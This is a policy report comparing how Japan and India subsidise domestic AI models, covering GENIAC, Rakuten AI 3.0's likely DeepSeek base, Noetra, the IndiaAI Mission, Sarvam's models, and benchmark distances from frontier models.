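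The biggest awards to private companies in 2024 went to the hosting company Sakura Internet, with up to 50.1 billion yen, and to SoftBank, with up to 42.1 billion. In return, the companies were supposed to give promising developers priority on the new machines. SoftBank also trains its own models, so the state was subsidising a model developer as well as a computing provider.

### The main developers and their models

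| Developer | Model | Parameters | Starting weights | Public can download it? | Public help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred Networks | PLaMo-100B | 100 billion | Its own | Yes, for non-commercial use | GENIAC |
| SoftBank | Sarashina2-8x70B | About 460 billion | Its own | Yes, for non-commercial use | Data-centre subsidy |
| NTT | tsuzumi 2 | 30 billion | Its own | No | Mainly its own research budget |
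| National Institute of Informatics | LLM-jp-3 | 172 billion | Its own | Yes | Public institute; GENIAC |
| Stockmark | Stockmark-2 | 100 billion | Its own | Yes | GENIAC |
| ABEJA | ABEJA-Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 | Yes | GENIAC |
| Rakuten | Rakuten AI 3.0 | 671 billion | Very probably DeepSeek V3 | Yes | GENIAC |

Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B on 2 trillion tokens in GENIAC's first cycle and has since focused on smaller models for Japanese businesses. NTT, the former telephone monopoly, designed tsuzumi 2 to run on a single chip so that banks, hospitals and town halls can keep it on their own premises. SoftBank published its largest Sarashina model for researchers and sells smaller versions.

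The National Institute of Informatics is the only public body in the table. Its LLM-jp project publishes training data as well as weights, much as the Swiss universities do with Apertus. In *日本と ASEAN・グローバルサウスが構築すべき非覇権型 AI協力の枠組み*, 磯野 and 熊谷 (2026) of Japan's Institute of Developing Economies write that LLM-jp-4, released in April 2026, drew attention for its transparency and good Japanese. They think companies and local governments could use it with confidence. They consider it a high-quality model for Japanese speakers, but say it can't compete on the world market because the institute still lacks data, chips, money and people.

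### Rakuten AI 3.0

Rakuten, an online retail and telecoms group, won support in the third cycle. RCR Wireless' *Rakuten gets involved in Japanese gen AI initiative* described a plan for a lightweight Japanese model with better memory. In December 2025 the company announced a much larger model, with about 700 billion parameters, and called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model. It said it had built the model by "leveraging the best models from the open source community" and adding its own data, engineering and research (Rakuten (2025)). When it published the weights in March 2026, it shortened the phrase to "the best from the open source community" (Rakuten (2026)). Neither announcement named a base model.

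Users found one within a day. The model's configuration file gave its type as "deepseek_v3", and its 61 layers and other dimensions matched those of DeepSeek V3, according to King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026). The Taiwanese site is scornful of Rakuten, but other documents support it on this point. Rakuten's own model card gives 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion in use for each token, the same figures as DeepSeek's (Rakuten (2026)). *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, from rakuten-junliu, states that a compressed copy of the model has the DeepSeek-V3 architecture.

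Rakuten could have copied DeepSeek's architecture without starting from its weights, so the company's descriptions of its other models are better evidence than the matching design. Rakuten says on its model page that its 7-billion-parameter model started from Mistral's weights and that Rakuten AI 2.0 mini was "trained from scratch". It makes neither statement about its largest model, although training 671 billion parameters from scratch would have been a greater achievement. Both sets of weights are public, so anyone with enough storage could settle the matter by comparing them.

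GENIAC allowed projects to build on existing models. NEDO required them to respect the intellectual property in those models, but they did not have to train from scratch. NEDO gave credit for openness but did not require it. ABEJA included the name of its Chinese base model in its own model's name, and a team from the first cycle cited DeepSeek's licence on its Hugging Face page.

Rakuten's handling of DeepSeek's licence was unusual. King of Computer Media reports that the company replaced DeepSeek's licence file with its own and added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright only after people complained. If so, the first upload probably broke the licence, which lets anyone reuse the model provided they keep the copyright notice. It may also have broken NEDO's rule on intellectual property.

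Officials may not have known which model Rakuten had started from, but the government shares some of the responsibility because they had an opportunity to ask. NEDO's rules for that cycle required recipients to report a press release about their results a month in advance and to agree the content with the agency. The December release includes a welcome from the head of METI's AI industry office.

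磯野 and 熊谷 say only that press reports pointed to a Chinese model, but they blame Rakuten for using the words "domestic AI" carelessly and so damaging trust in the whole industry. In South Korea, Naver lost its place for using two foreign encoders with frozen weights, whereas Rakuten became a shareholder in Japan's flagship AI company four months after the controversy.

### Should subsidies cover foreign base models?

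In May 2026 Hiroshi Mikitani, Rakuten's founder, told a government council that Japan would fall behind if it tried to make everything itself. He favoured building domestic AI on the best open models, which he said could combine economic security with good performance, as long as the base model raised no security problems. He also wanted ministries to buy such products. Rakuten would benefit from both policies.

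Test scores give the argument some support. Rakuten's December release compares models on Japanese MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions that GPT-4 marks out of ten. ABEJA's 32-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen, scored 8.04. PLaMo 2.1 Prime scored 7.85, and Stockmark's model, three times the size of ABEJA's, scored 7.48. But a foreign base does not guarantee a high score, since a 70-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama scored 6.51.

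Rakuten AI 3.0 came first with a score of 8.88, just ahead of GPT-4o, by then a fairly old model. The table omits DeepSeek V3, so readers cannot tell how much of the score comes from Rakuten's work and how much was inherited from DeepSeek's model, which is what a funder would most want to know.

Mikitani is probably right if the goal is a good Japanese model that companies can run on their own machines. In trials, Rakuten reported savings of up to 90 percent compared with the price of leading commercial models. But METI has said from the start that GENIAC exists to build up Japan's ability to develop foundation models, and adapting someone else's model builds only part of that ability. The ministry could pay for both kinds of work if it required every recipient to name its starting weights. The fourth-cycle form, which NEDO published in January 2026, two months before the Rakuten affair,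 comes close to this because it includes a question about whether a model will be trained from scratch.

### Noetra and the trillion yen

In December 2025, Çelebi's *Japan's $6 billion bet on domestic foundational AI* reported that the government would give about 1 trillion yen over five years to a company planned by around ten firms, including SoftBank. The company existed by April 2026. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda each held more than 10 percent of it (Jiji Press, *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI*, 2026). The company was expected to build a model with about a trillion parameters, which DIGITIMES noted would exceed existing Japanese models of around 700 billion. Rakuten's model is the obvious example of one with around 700 billion.

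By July the company had a name, Noetra, and a total of 44 shareholders, according to a joint release from Noetra and its founders. *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* (Stan, 2026) instead reports 44 shareholders in addition to the four founders. The release names 42 participants, including Fanuc, Hitachi, Japan's three largest banks, Preferred Networks and Rakuten, but not NTT or Toyota.

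The public commitment is also smaller than many headlines suggest. On 30 June the ministry said it would provide 387.3 billion yen, about $2.5 billion, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project*. The trillion yen figure covers the whole scheme. NEDO chose two teams for it. AIST formally leads Noetra's team, according to MLex's *Japan launches advanced AI model project for physical AI* (2026), though most reports describe Noetra as the leader.

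Noetra's plan has changed too. The July release gives no parameter count and puts robots at the centre:

- **By March 2027:** the first versions of a reasoning model that handles Japanese well and can serve as the core of AI agents.
- **Fiscal 2028:** a model that processes text, images, video and sound together.
- **Fiscal 2030:** a model that understands physical space well enough to work in factories and vehicles.

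The government hopes to have 10 million AI robots at work by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). Japan has strong robot makers and decades of factory data, so robotics is a more promising field for it to compete in than chatbots. Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, who came from SoftBank, has called the company a last chance for the country.

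Noetra intends to start building a data centre in April 2027 and to switch on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips there in June 2028. The site will be in Sakai, near Osaka, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). Until the chips are running, Noetra will rent computing from providers in Japan. Fiscal 2028 ends in March 2029, so the second model would have at most ten months on the new machines.

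It is also unclear who will pay for Noetra's chips. South Korea has budgeted the equivalent of about $2.9 billion for 10,000 Vera Rubin chips. At that price, Noetra's would cost $8 billion, more than three times the ministry's commitment and more than the entire trillion yen. The two countries may count chips differently or include different equipment in their figures, but the shareholders will probably have to contribute a great deal.

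Noetra is the first Japanese developer that clearly passes the money test, because it would hardly exist on this scale without public funds. It also passes the aims test, since NEDO's scheme specifies multimodal models for robots and machines.

### Many small bets or one large one

METI had reasons to spread its money at first. Capable start-ups lacked chips and data, and the ministry stressed in a notice on GENIAC's next call for proposals that the technology was changing quickly and unpredictably. When nobody knows which approach will win, a government learns more from ten small grants than from one large one, and more people get training.

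The drawback is that the awards are small. An average fourth-cycle award, plus the third of the cost that a start-up covers itself, comes to about $5.9 million. King of Computer Media puts the cost of training DeepSeek V3 at $5 million to $6 million, so that sum might just pay for one successful run, but not for the experiments and years of salaries that come before it. Adapting a foreign model is the sensible choice for most companies on that budget.

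Tamba wants Noetra to bring Japan's scattered researchers together. 磯野 and 熊谷 agree that money and talent are spread too thinly, but they doubt that Japan can compete directly with American and Chinese developers. They want it to work with Southeast Asian countries on transparent models for local languages instead.

Concentration has its own risks. Noetra relies on engineers on loan from its members, who may take what they learn back to their employers. That would spread skills through the industry but could leave Noetra without a stable team. SoftBank also has divided interests, because it supplies Noetra with computing infrastructure and, through a joint venture, sells OpenAI's technology to Japanese companies (SoftBank (2026)). Like G42 in Abu Dhabi, it can do well even if the domestic model does not.

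The ministry committed to the trillion-yen scheme before anyone had properly evaluated its smaller programmes. In mid-January 2026 NEDO was still looking for a contractor to study how Japan should develop foundation models and get the most from GENIAC. It opened the fourth cycle two weeks later and began taking proposals for the larger scheme in March. Outsiders cannot easily do the evaluation themselves, because NEDO selects projects in private and does not answer questions about its deliberations. ABEJA and Turing have each won four times. They may have won on merit, but this is hard to check because Japan publishes nothing like the score sheets that let Koreans argue about Motif.

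Noetra's first model is due by the end of March 2027 and construction of the data centre starts in April, so the ministry could test the model before most of the money is spent on chips.

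## Public computing for chosen developers: India's sovereign models

India subsidises computing for AI developers and also arranges the supply of chips, whereas Japan refunds part of a developer's computing bill but leaves the developer to find the chips. The IndiaAI Mission, a programme of India's electronics and IT ministry (MeitY), gets private data centres to offer AI chips at a low fixed price and pays part of that price for approved users. Most of the subsidy goes to a handful of developers that the ministry has chosen to build Indian models. In return, the government may use those models for public purposes and may become a shareholder in the companies.

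### A large budget, slowly spent

The Cabinet approved the mission on 7 March 2024 with 10,372 crore rupees over five years. A crore is ten million, so the sum was worth about $1.25 billion at the time. MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a reply to a question in Parliament, gives the split:

| Component | Crore rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563 | 44% |
| Innovation Centre, which supports the Indian models | 1,971 | 19% |
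| Start-up financing | 1,943 | 19% |
| Skills | 883 | 9% |
| Applications | 689 | 7% |
| Datasets | 200 | 2% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |
| Overheads | 103 | 1% |

The government has spent little of this money. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the mission spent 19 crore in its first financial year. The government budgeted 2,000 crore for the second year, then cut the estimate to 800 crore. It budgeted 1,000 crore for the third, which ends in March 2027. Even if the ministry spends all of that, it will have used about 18 percent of the money after three of the mission's five years. In 2025 unnamed sources spoke of nearly doubling the outlay, but the ministry has so far struggled to spend the original amount.

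### How the state pools private chips

The government owns none of the chips in the pool. In August 2024 the ministry asked cloud and data-centre companies to name an hourly price for each type of chip they could supply. The lowest bid sets the price for each type, and other bidders may join if they match it. Approved users book time on the chips, and the mission pays up to 40 percent of the cost, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025).

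The lowest bid for one common version of Nvidia's H100 was 170 rupees an hour. A 40 percent subsidy reduces that to 102 rupees, or a little over a dollar. Lokmat Times (2025) reported that by July 2025 users were paying 92 rupees an hour for an H100 and about 65 on average across all GPU types.

The ministry's own comparison exaggerates the saving. The ministry lists the market price of a single H100 of this kind as 480 rupees an hour but the price of a set of eight as 11,208 rupees, or 1,401 per chip, which yields an 88 percent discount on the set. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw has put the world price at $2.50 to $3 an hour, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. The Indian discount from that price is closer to half.

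The first round of bidding brought in 18,693 chips from ten companies, and by March 2026 the official total was 38,231 (Lokmat Times (2026)). These are chips that companies have agreed to supply, and data centres had installed only about half of them when the total was about 34,000, according to Outlook Business. In February 2026 Vaishnaw said India would add 20,000 more within a week (Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026)). A government page from Digital India, last updated in November, still gives the total as just over 38,000.

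### From shortage to surplus

By October 2026 officials had the opposite worry. One said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) that there was "not enough uptake" of the chips in India. The ministry therefore plans to let the data centres sell time on them to anyone in the world at commercial rates. For its next 10,000 chips, it will now buy five years of time in advance and hand it out as people apply.

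That could be expensive. Ten thousand chips running for five years provide 438 million chip-hours. Officials cited current bids such as 57 rupees an hour for an Intel chip and 168 for an AMD chip. At those prices, the purchase would cost between 2,500 crore and 7,400 crore rupees, while the mission's whole computing budget is 4,563 crore. Long contracts should be cheaper than hourly ones, but the state would now also pay for unused hours.

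It is hard to tell how heavily the existing chips are used. Vaishnaw told Parliament in July that the mission had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects (ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026)). The full pool could deliver that in about ten days. But Sarvam AI, the best-known of the chosen developers, reportedly got 4,096 H100s for six months, which is nearly 18 million chip-hours. Either the parliamentary figure leaves out some of the largest allocations or Sarvam got much less than reported.

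### How the ministry picks developers

The ministry invited proposals for Indian foundation models on 30 January 2025 and received 506 in three months, according to IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models*. A panel of experts judges the team, the technical plan, the data, the timetable, the likely uses and the budget. The call, which the newspaper Janmabhumi reproduced, gives no weights for these criteria, so a losing applicant has less basis for challenging a decision than Motif had in South Korea.

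Applicants must train on Indian data but need not train from scratch. Abhishek Singh, the official who ran the mission, said a proposal could build on an existing open model if it convinced the experts (Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*). Under that rule, Naver's use of borrowed encoders would not have been an obstacle.

Accounts differ on how much of these developers' computing bill the state pays. PIB, the government's press office, has put the share at up to 25 percent, while Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* cites a source who said model builders pay nothing. Sarvam's first award suggests a figure in between. Its subsidy of 98.68 crore rupees, spread over 18 million chip-hours, comes to 55 rupees an hour, about 40 percent of a typical H100 bid.

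### What the government gets

Under the call, the developer keeps the intellectual property and the government gets a perpetual licence to use the model for public purposes. This meets the first-use test, since no other customer gets these terms. The licence is most valuable when the developer keeps the model's weights private.

The call does not require open release. Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, asked why privately funded start-ups could publish their work while Sarvam's taxpayer-subsidised work stayed closed. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar answered that Sarvam was giving the state equity in exchange for computing, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. Sarvam then promised to publish the models anyway.

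The equity takes the form of compulsorily convertible debentures, which must later turn into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reported in June 2026 that they would probably convert into 1 to 2 percent of Sarvam in a funding round that valued it at about $1.5 billion. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, more than the first subsidy of about $12 million, though later subsidies may have raised the government's cost. A stake this small gives the government no control, so Sarvam counts as state-backed mainly under the money test.

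### The chosen developers

The ministry picked Sarvam first, in April 2025. A month later it added three more start-ups, Soket, Gnani and Gan AI (PIB, *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs*, 2025). Soket planned a general model of 120 billion parameters, Gan AI one of 70 billion and Gnani a voice model of 14 billion. By February 2026 the ministry had picked twelve developers, according to PIB, including two sizeable companies, Fractal Analytics and Tech Mahindra. By July it was backing 20 proposals, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones.

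BharatGen, the academic consortium, is the most public of them and received government research funding before the mission chose it. It builds multilingual models and presented Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model, in February 2026.

Counts of finished models vary because "launch" can mean anything from an onstage demonstration to a file that anyone can download. Tech Observer's *IndiaAI Mission launches four sovereign AI models for Indian languages* reports that Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket launched models at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that month. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* counts three models launched by the same date. In July, Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission* reported that developers had released five of the 20 models. Some of the developers had then been at work for less than a year.

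### Sarvam's change of method

Sarvam has both adapted foreign models and trained its own. In May 2025, a month after the ministry chose it, the company released Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model built from the weights of Mistral Small, a French open-weight model. Sarvam reported that its further training had raised scores on Indian-language tests by an average of 20 percent. Deedy Das, an investor at the American firm Menlo Ventures, called the result "embarrassing", noting that the model had only 23 downloads in two days. Two days of downloads are poor evidence of quality. The more lasting complaint was that a company chosen to build a sovereign model had started from a foreign one.

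Sarvam addressed that complaint with its next large models. It presented Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B at the summit on 18 February 2026 and published the weights in March under the Apache 2.0 licence. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* states that the company trained both from scratch, in India, on the mission's chips. The smaller model was trained on 16 trillion tokens and the larger on 12 trillion, with a substantial share in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Both are mixture-of-experts models, like SK Telecom's. Sarvam 30B uses only 2.4 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual estimate its training took about 2.3 × 10²³ operations, a sixteenth of what Falcon 180B needed in 2023.

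Kumar told the summit that Sarvam had built everything from scratch "with no data dependency" (Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026)), but the quoted phrase is an overstatement. According to the company's own technical account, it took training questions from open datasets and used other developers' open models to discard those that were too easy or too hard, though it wrote the answers to the first set of questions internally. None of this would break the Korean rule.

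Sarvam compared the larger model with three open-weight models of similar size, from Zhipu, OpenAI and Alibaba:

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 25) | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
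| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
| Multi-step tasks with tools (Tau2) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |

Sarvam tested its own models, and the competing models were five to seven months old. The post also contains at least one error. Its table gives Sarvam 30B a score of 80.0 on AIME, but the text gives 88.3, which is the larger model's score. Still, a start-up that had been adapting a French model nine months earlier had roughly matched good open models of similar size, except at repairing software.

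Sarvam wrote its own test for Indian languages. It translated 110 English questions into 22 languages, each in the native script and in Latin letters, and had Google's Gemini 3 choose the better answer in each pair. Sarvam 105B won about 90 percent of the comparisons. Translated questions may differ from what Indians actually ask, and an American model is a questionable judge of fluency in Indian languages, but Sarvam published the questions so others can repeat the test.

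Sarvam's next model is still only a plan. In August 2026, 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026) reported that the company intended to release a trillion-parameter model within six months. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Sarvam's investor Lightspeed, promised that it would be globally competitive.

### Why Indian scripts cost more

The best technical argument for an Indian model concerns the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. A common type builds its list of tokens as follows:

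1. It starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text.
2. It counts which two neighbouring tokens occur together most often in a large sample of text.
3. It joins that pair into a new token and adds it to the list.
4. It repeats the count until the list is full, usually at 100,000 tokens or more.

If the sample is mostly English, most of the joins will combine pieces of English text. The word "hello" starts as five bytes and soon becomes a single token. The Hindi greeting नमस्ते (namaste) has six characters of three bytes each, so it starts as 18 pieces and needs many more joins to become a single token. A tokenizer trained on little Hindi stops joining the pieces long before then.

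When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for one short greeting in many languages, under its old tokenizer and its new one:

| Language | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 |
| Tamil | 116 | 35 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 |

Developers charge by the token, so under the old tokenizer the Telugu greeting cost almost six times as much as the English one. The number of attention comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens, so the Telugu greeting required about 35 times as many. It also filled the context, the limited number of tokens the model can process at once, almost six times as fast.

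Sarvam reported in 2024 that its small model Sarvam-1 used 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per word in Indian scripts, while other multilingual models used 4 to 8. Sarvam 30B's context of 32,000 tokens would hold between 15,000 and 23,000 words at Sarvam-1's rates, but only 4,000 to 8,000 at the other models' rates.

Developers who adapt a foreign model largely inherit its tokenizer, because the model has learned separate weights for every token in its vocabulary. Sarvam ran into this limit when it built a translation model on Google's open Gemma 3. It still wanted better tokenizer support for Manipuri, Santali and Kashmiri, according to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*.

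However, OpenAI's figures weaken the argument in the case of widely spoken languages. Its new tokenizer cut the number of tokens needed for Hindi from 3.3 times that for English to 1.3 times, without any work by Indian labs. The argument is much stronger for Santali and Manipuri, where Sarvam claims its largest advantage.

### Should India train large models at all?

In October 2024, Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys, made the best-known argument against India building its own large models. He would leave that to Silicon Valley companies with billions to spend, and have Indians use those models to build small models and applications quickly. Sarvam's business offers some support for this view. Its translation model, adapted from a base model trained by Google, was handling more than 100,000 requests a week, and customers presumably did not mind Google's role.

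Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other co-founder, argues that India must invest in its own models, computing and talent to depend less on foreign platforms (Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026)). He was speaking four days after Washington's order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. He had a financial interest in the argument, having just raised money for this purpose, but the order was real evidence for it. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because Sarvam's models also run on foreign chips.

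Vaishnaw has taken a middle position. According to Business Standard, the minister said in September 2025 that India would still need large models but would prefer small ones for fields such as health, farming and law. Jain and Thakur, who work for the government's chief scientific adviser, likewise argue for small specialised models that build on large ones, though this leaves open whose large models they would build on.

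Some critics accept the goal but object to how the ministry pursues it. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that computing gets cheaper every year without Indian help, while nobody else will collect good text and speech in India's languages. The budget allocates 23 times as much to computing as to datasets. Reaching a given level of ability does get cheaper, but keeping up with the leading models gets more expensive, because each new generation takes more computing than the last. The criticism about data is harder to answer, because better text in Santali would help every model, Indian or foreign.

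In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan object to concentrating the money. They cite the news site ThePrint's count of subsidies up to October 2026, which totaled 1,275 crore rupees. Foundation-model builders received 83 percent, while researchers, students and fellows received 0.8 percent. This concentration may be one reason chips are idle. If few people outside the chosen companies can get a useful allocation, the ministry can't infer much from low demand about how many Indians could use the computers.

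Their article followed Sarvam's announcement in November that it would also host other developers' open-weight models, several of them Chinese. Some Indians asked whether a company with subsidised chips should do this. Hosting these models is a sensible hedge for Sarvam's shareholders, who may soon include the government, and G42 and SoftBank have made the same hedge.

The programme has at least been cheap. The model builders' share of the subsidy is a little over $100 million, about a thirtieth of what South Korea has set aside for its frontier programme. In return, India has two solid open-weight models from Sarvam, several smaller ones from other teams, and engineers who have trained a large model from scratch. It is less clear whether a trillion-parameter model would be worth a much larger subsidy, and the ministry could reasonably wait to see who uses the existing 105-billion-parameter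 model.

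## How far the models are from the frontier

Sarvam compared its largest model with open models of similar size, none of which was the best model available. A comparison with the frontier is harsher because it uses the most capable models of any size.

A model's distance from the frontier can be measured by its score on a common test, by the number of months since a leading lab reached the same score, or by the number of operations used in training. These measures can give very different results. Motif 3, the highest-scoring model in South Korea's competition, had 75 percent of the top score in August 2026 and was about ten months behind on a test of software repair. But its training took about one five-hundredth of the computation that the research group Epoch AI has estimated for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025.

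### Scores in August 2026

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is the best common test, but its contents change often, so only scores from the same version are comparable. The Korean scores came from version 4.1.1, according to Edaily. Claude Opus 5 led that version with 63 when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched it on 6 August. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE*). Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, was astonished that a far smaller Chinese model did so well. Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026) covers a second Upstage model, which the company sells but did not enter in the competition. Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE vs K2-V2* gives scores for two older models, one from LG and one from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI.

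| Model | Developer | Score (v4.1.1) | Share of top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, US | 63 | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 60 | 95% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 52 | 83% |
| Motif 3 | Motif, South Korea | 47 | 75% |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage, South Korea | 42 | 67% |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage, South Korea | 37 | 59% |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom, South Korea | 35 | 56% |
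| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG, South Korea | 31 | 49% |
| K-EXAONE | LG, South Korea | 22 | 35% |
| K2-V2 | MBZUAI, UAE | 14 | 22% |

Kimi K3 reached the 95 percent that Seoul had set as the target for its own labs. No Korean model came close, but Artificial Analysis called South Korea a clear third behind the United States and China (Kim, 2026, *AAII*). Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential adviser on AI, went further, saying that South Korea had passed the United States in open-weight models. He was right about the top scores that month. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) put Motif 3 comfortably ahead of Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra, then the best American open models. But this comparison leaves out the best models from the strongest American labs, which are closed.

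India is further behind. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) reported April scores of 18 and 12 for the two models, on an earlier and probably easier version of the benchmark. The Emirati score is out of date because MBZUAI has since released K2 Horizon, whose largest model has more than five times as many parameters as K2-V2. For Japan, the most useful comparison is still the one Rakuten made with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

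### Why the scores keep changing

Comparing scores from different versions can be misleading, as LG's results show. On the August version, K-EXAONE scores 22 and its successor scores 31, a gain of nine points in seven months. The Korea Times (2026) reported in January that K-EXAONE had scored 32, but that was on an earlier version, so comparing it with the successor's 31 would wrongly suggest a slight decline.

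The leaders' scores have moved just as much. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 at the start of September, the highest score Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured by then. It scored 53 on version 4.3 and now scores 50 on version 5.0 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.1*). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, according to Artificial Analysis. That score was probably also on version 5.0, so it would be a large improvement on Fable 5.1 and cannot be compared with Motif's 47.

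Weaker models' scores have fallen especially sharply on harder versions of the tests. Artificial Analysis' *A.X-K2* reports that SK Telecom's A.X K2 fell from 35 to 9, and that the median for large open-weight models is 23. A.X K2's August score was a little over half of Fable 5.1's September score, but on the current tests it scores less than a fifth as high as Fable 5.1.

Part of the reason is how the newer tests award points. One of them, GDP.pdf, sets 100 tasks based on long professional documents and checks the answers against 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. A model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. Suppose it meets each criterion with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of passing the task is then

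*p*¹³

A model that meets 95 percent of the criteria passes about half of the tasks, while one that meets 80 percent passes only about 5 percent. Motif 3 scores 5 percent on this test, according to *Motif 3*, a page by Opper, a company that sells access to models. It may therefore meet about 80 percent of the criteria. That might be enough for a clerk who wants a first draft, but a lawyer who needs a finished document would still have to check all of it.

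### What the index leaves out

The Artificial Analysis index consists mostly of English text tasks. Version 5.0.1 gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and a general category that includes factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis reports results in other languages, including Korean, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi, in a separate index with only about 400 questions per language. Those questions are multiple choice, so they are a poor test of how well a model writes.

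A Korean model might therefore be better for Koreans than its score suggests. Upstage's paper *Solar Open 2* offers only weak support for this. On CLIcK, a test of Korean language and culture, Solar Open 2 scored 90.7, against 89.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model of similar size, and 89.6 for OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini. The Chinese model was slightly better on professional knowledge and medical questions. Upstage's comparison included only the smaller models from the big American companies, so the best foreign models may well do better in Korean too.

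The clearest local advantage was on a set of Korean office tasks, where Solar Open 2 scored 86.8 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4. But Upstage wrote the test itself, and DeepSeek's model scored 85.0. Results in local languages are worth checking as well as the index, but in Korean, at least, the gap is not much smaller.

### Months behind

A lag in months is easier to picture than a score. To estimate it, one finds when a leading lab first passed the score that the later model has now reached. SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, has been in use long enough for a rough calculation with the developers' own figures:

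- **Motif 3** scored 76.2 in July 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had passed that mark in September 2025, about ten months earlier.
- **Solar Open 2** scored 70.4 in the same month. Claude Sonnet 4 had passed that in May 2025, fourteen months earlier.
- **Sarvam 105B** scored 45.0 in February 2026. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed that in October 2024, sixteen months earlier.

These figures probably understate the gap. Each developer runs the test with its own supporting software, and the problems are public, so newer models are more likely to have been trained on them. A model can also be a year behind on an old test and much further behind on tasks that the leading models could not do until recently. A.X K2's score of 9 suggests a gap of this kind.

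### Training computation

Developers rarely publish how much computation they used, but outsiders can estimate what a given number of chips can do:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. A training run on 1,000 of these chips for 180 days (15.6 million seconds), at 40 percent utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved in practice), would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

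Each Korean team gets 1,000 chips for six months. The ministry's briefing, as 안 reported it, could also mean that the three teams share 1,000 chips, but each chip would then cost about $21 an hour instead of $7, which is implausibly high.

Forty percent utilisation is optimistic for these teams. Solar Open 2 uses 15 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 12 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Upstage reports using 2 million hours of B200 time, enough for 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations at peak speed, which implies utilisation of about 7 percent. Some of those hours may have gone to experiments and later stages of training. But if a Korean team uses its next 1,000 chips no better than Upstage did, it will get about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of what it would get at 40 percent utilisation.

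Washington first approved 35,000 GB300 chips for Humain. If each has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵, the same formula gives about 5 × 10²⁶.

| Training run or set of chips | Operations |
|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 7 × 10²³ |
| Motif 3 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Solar Open 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
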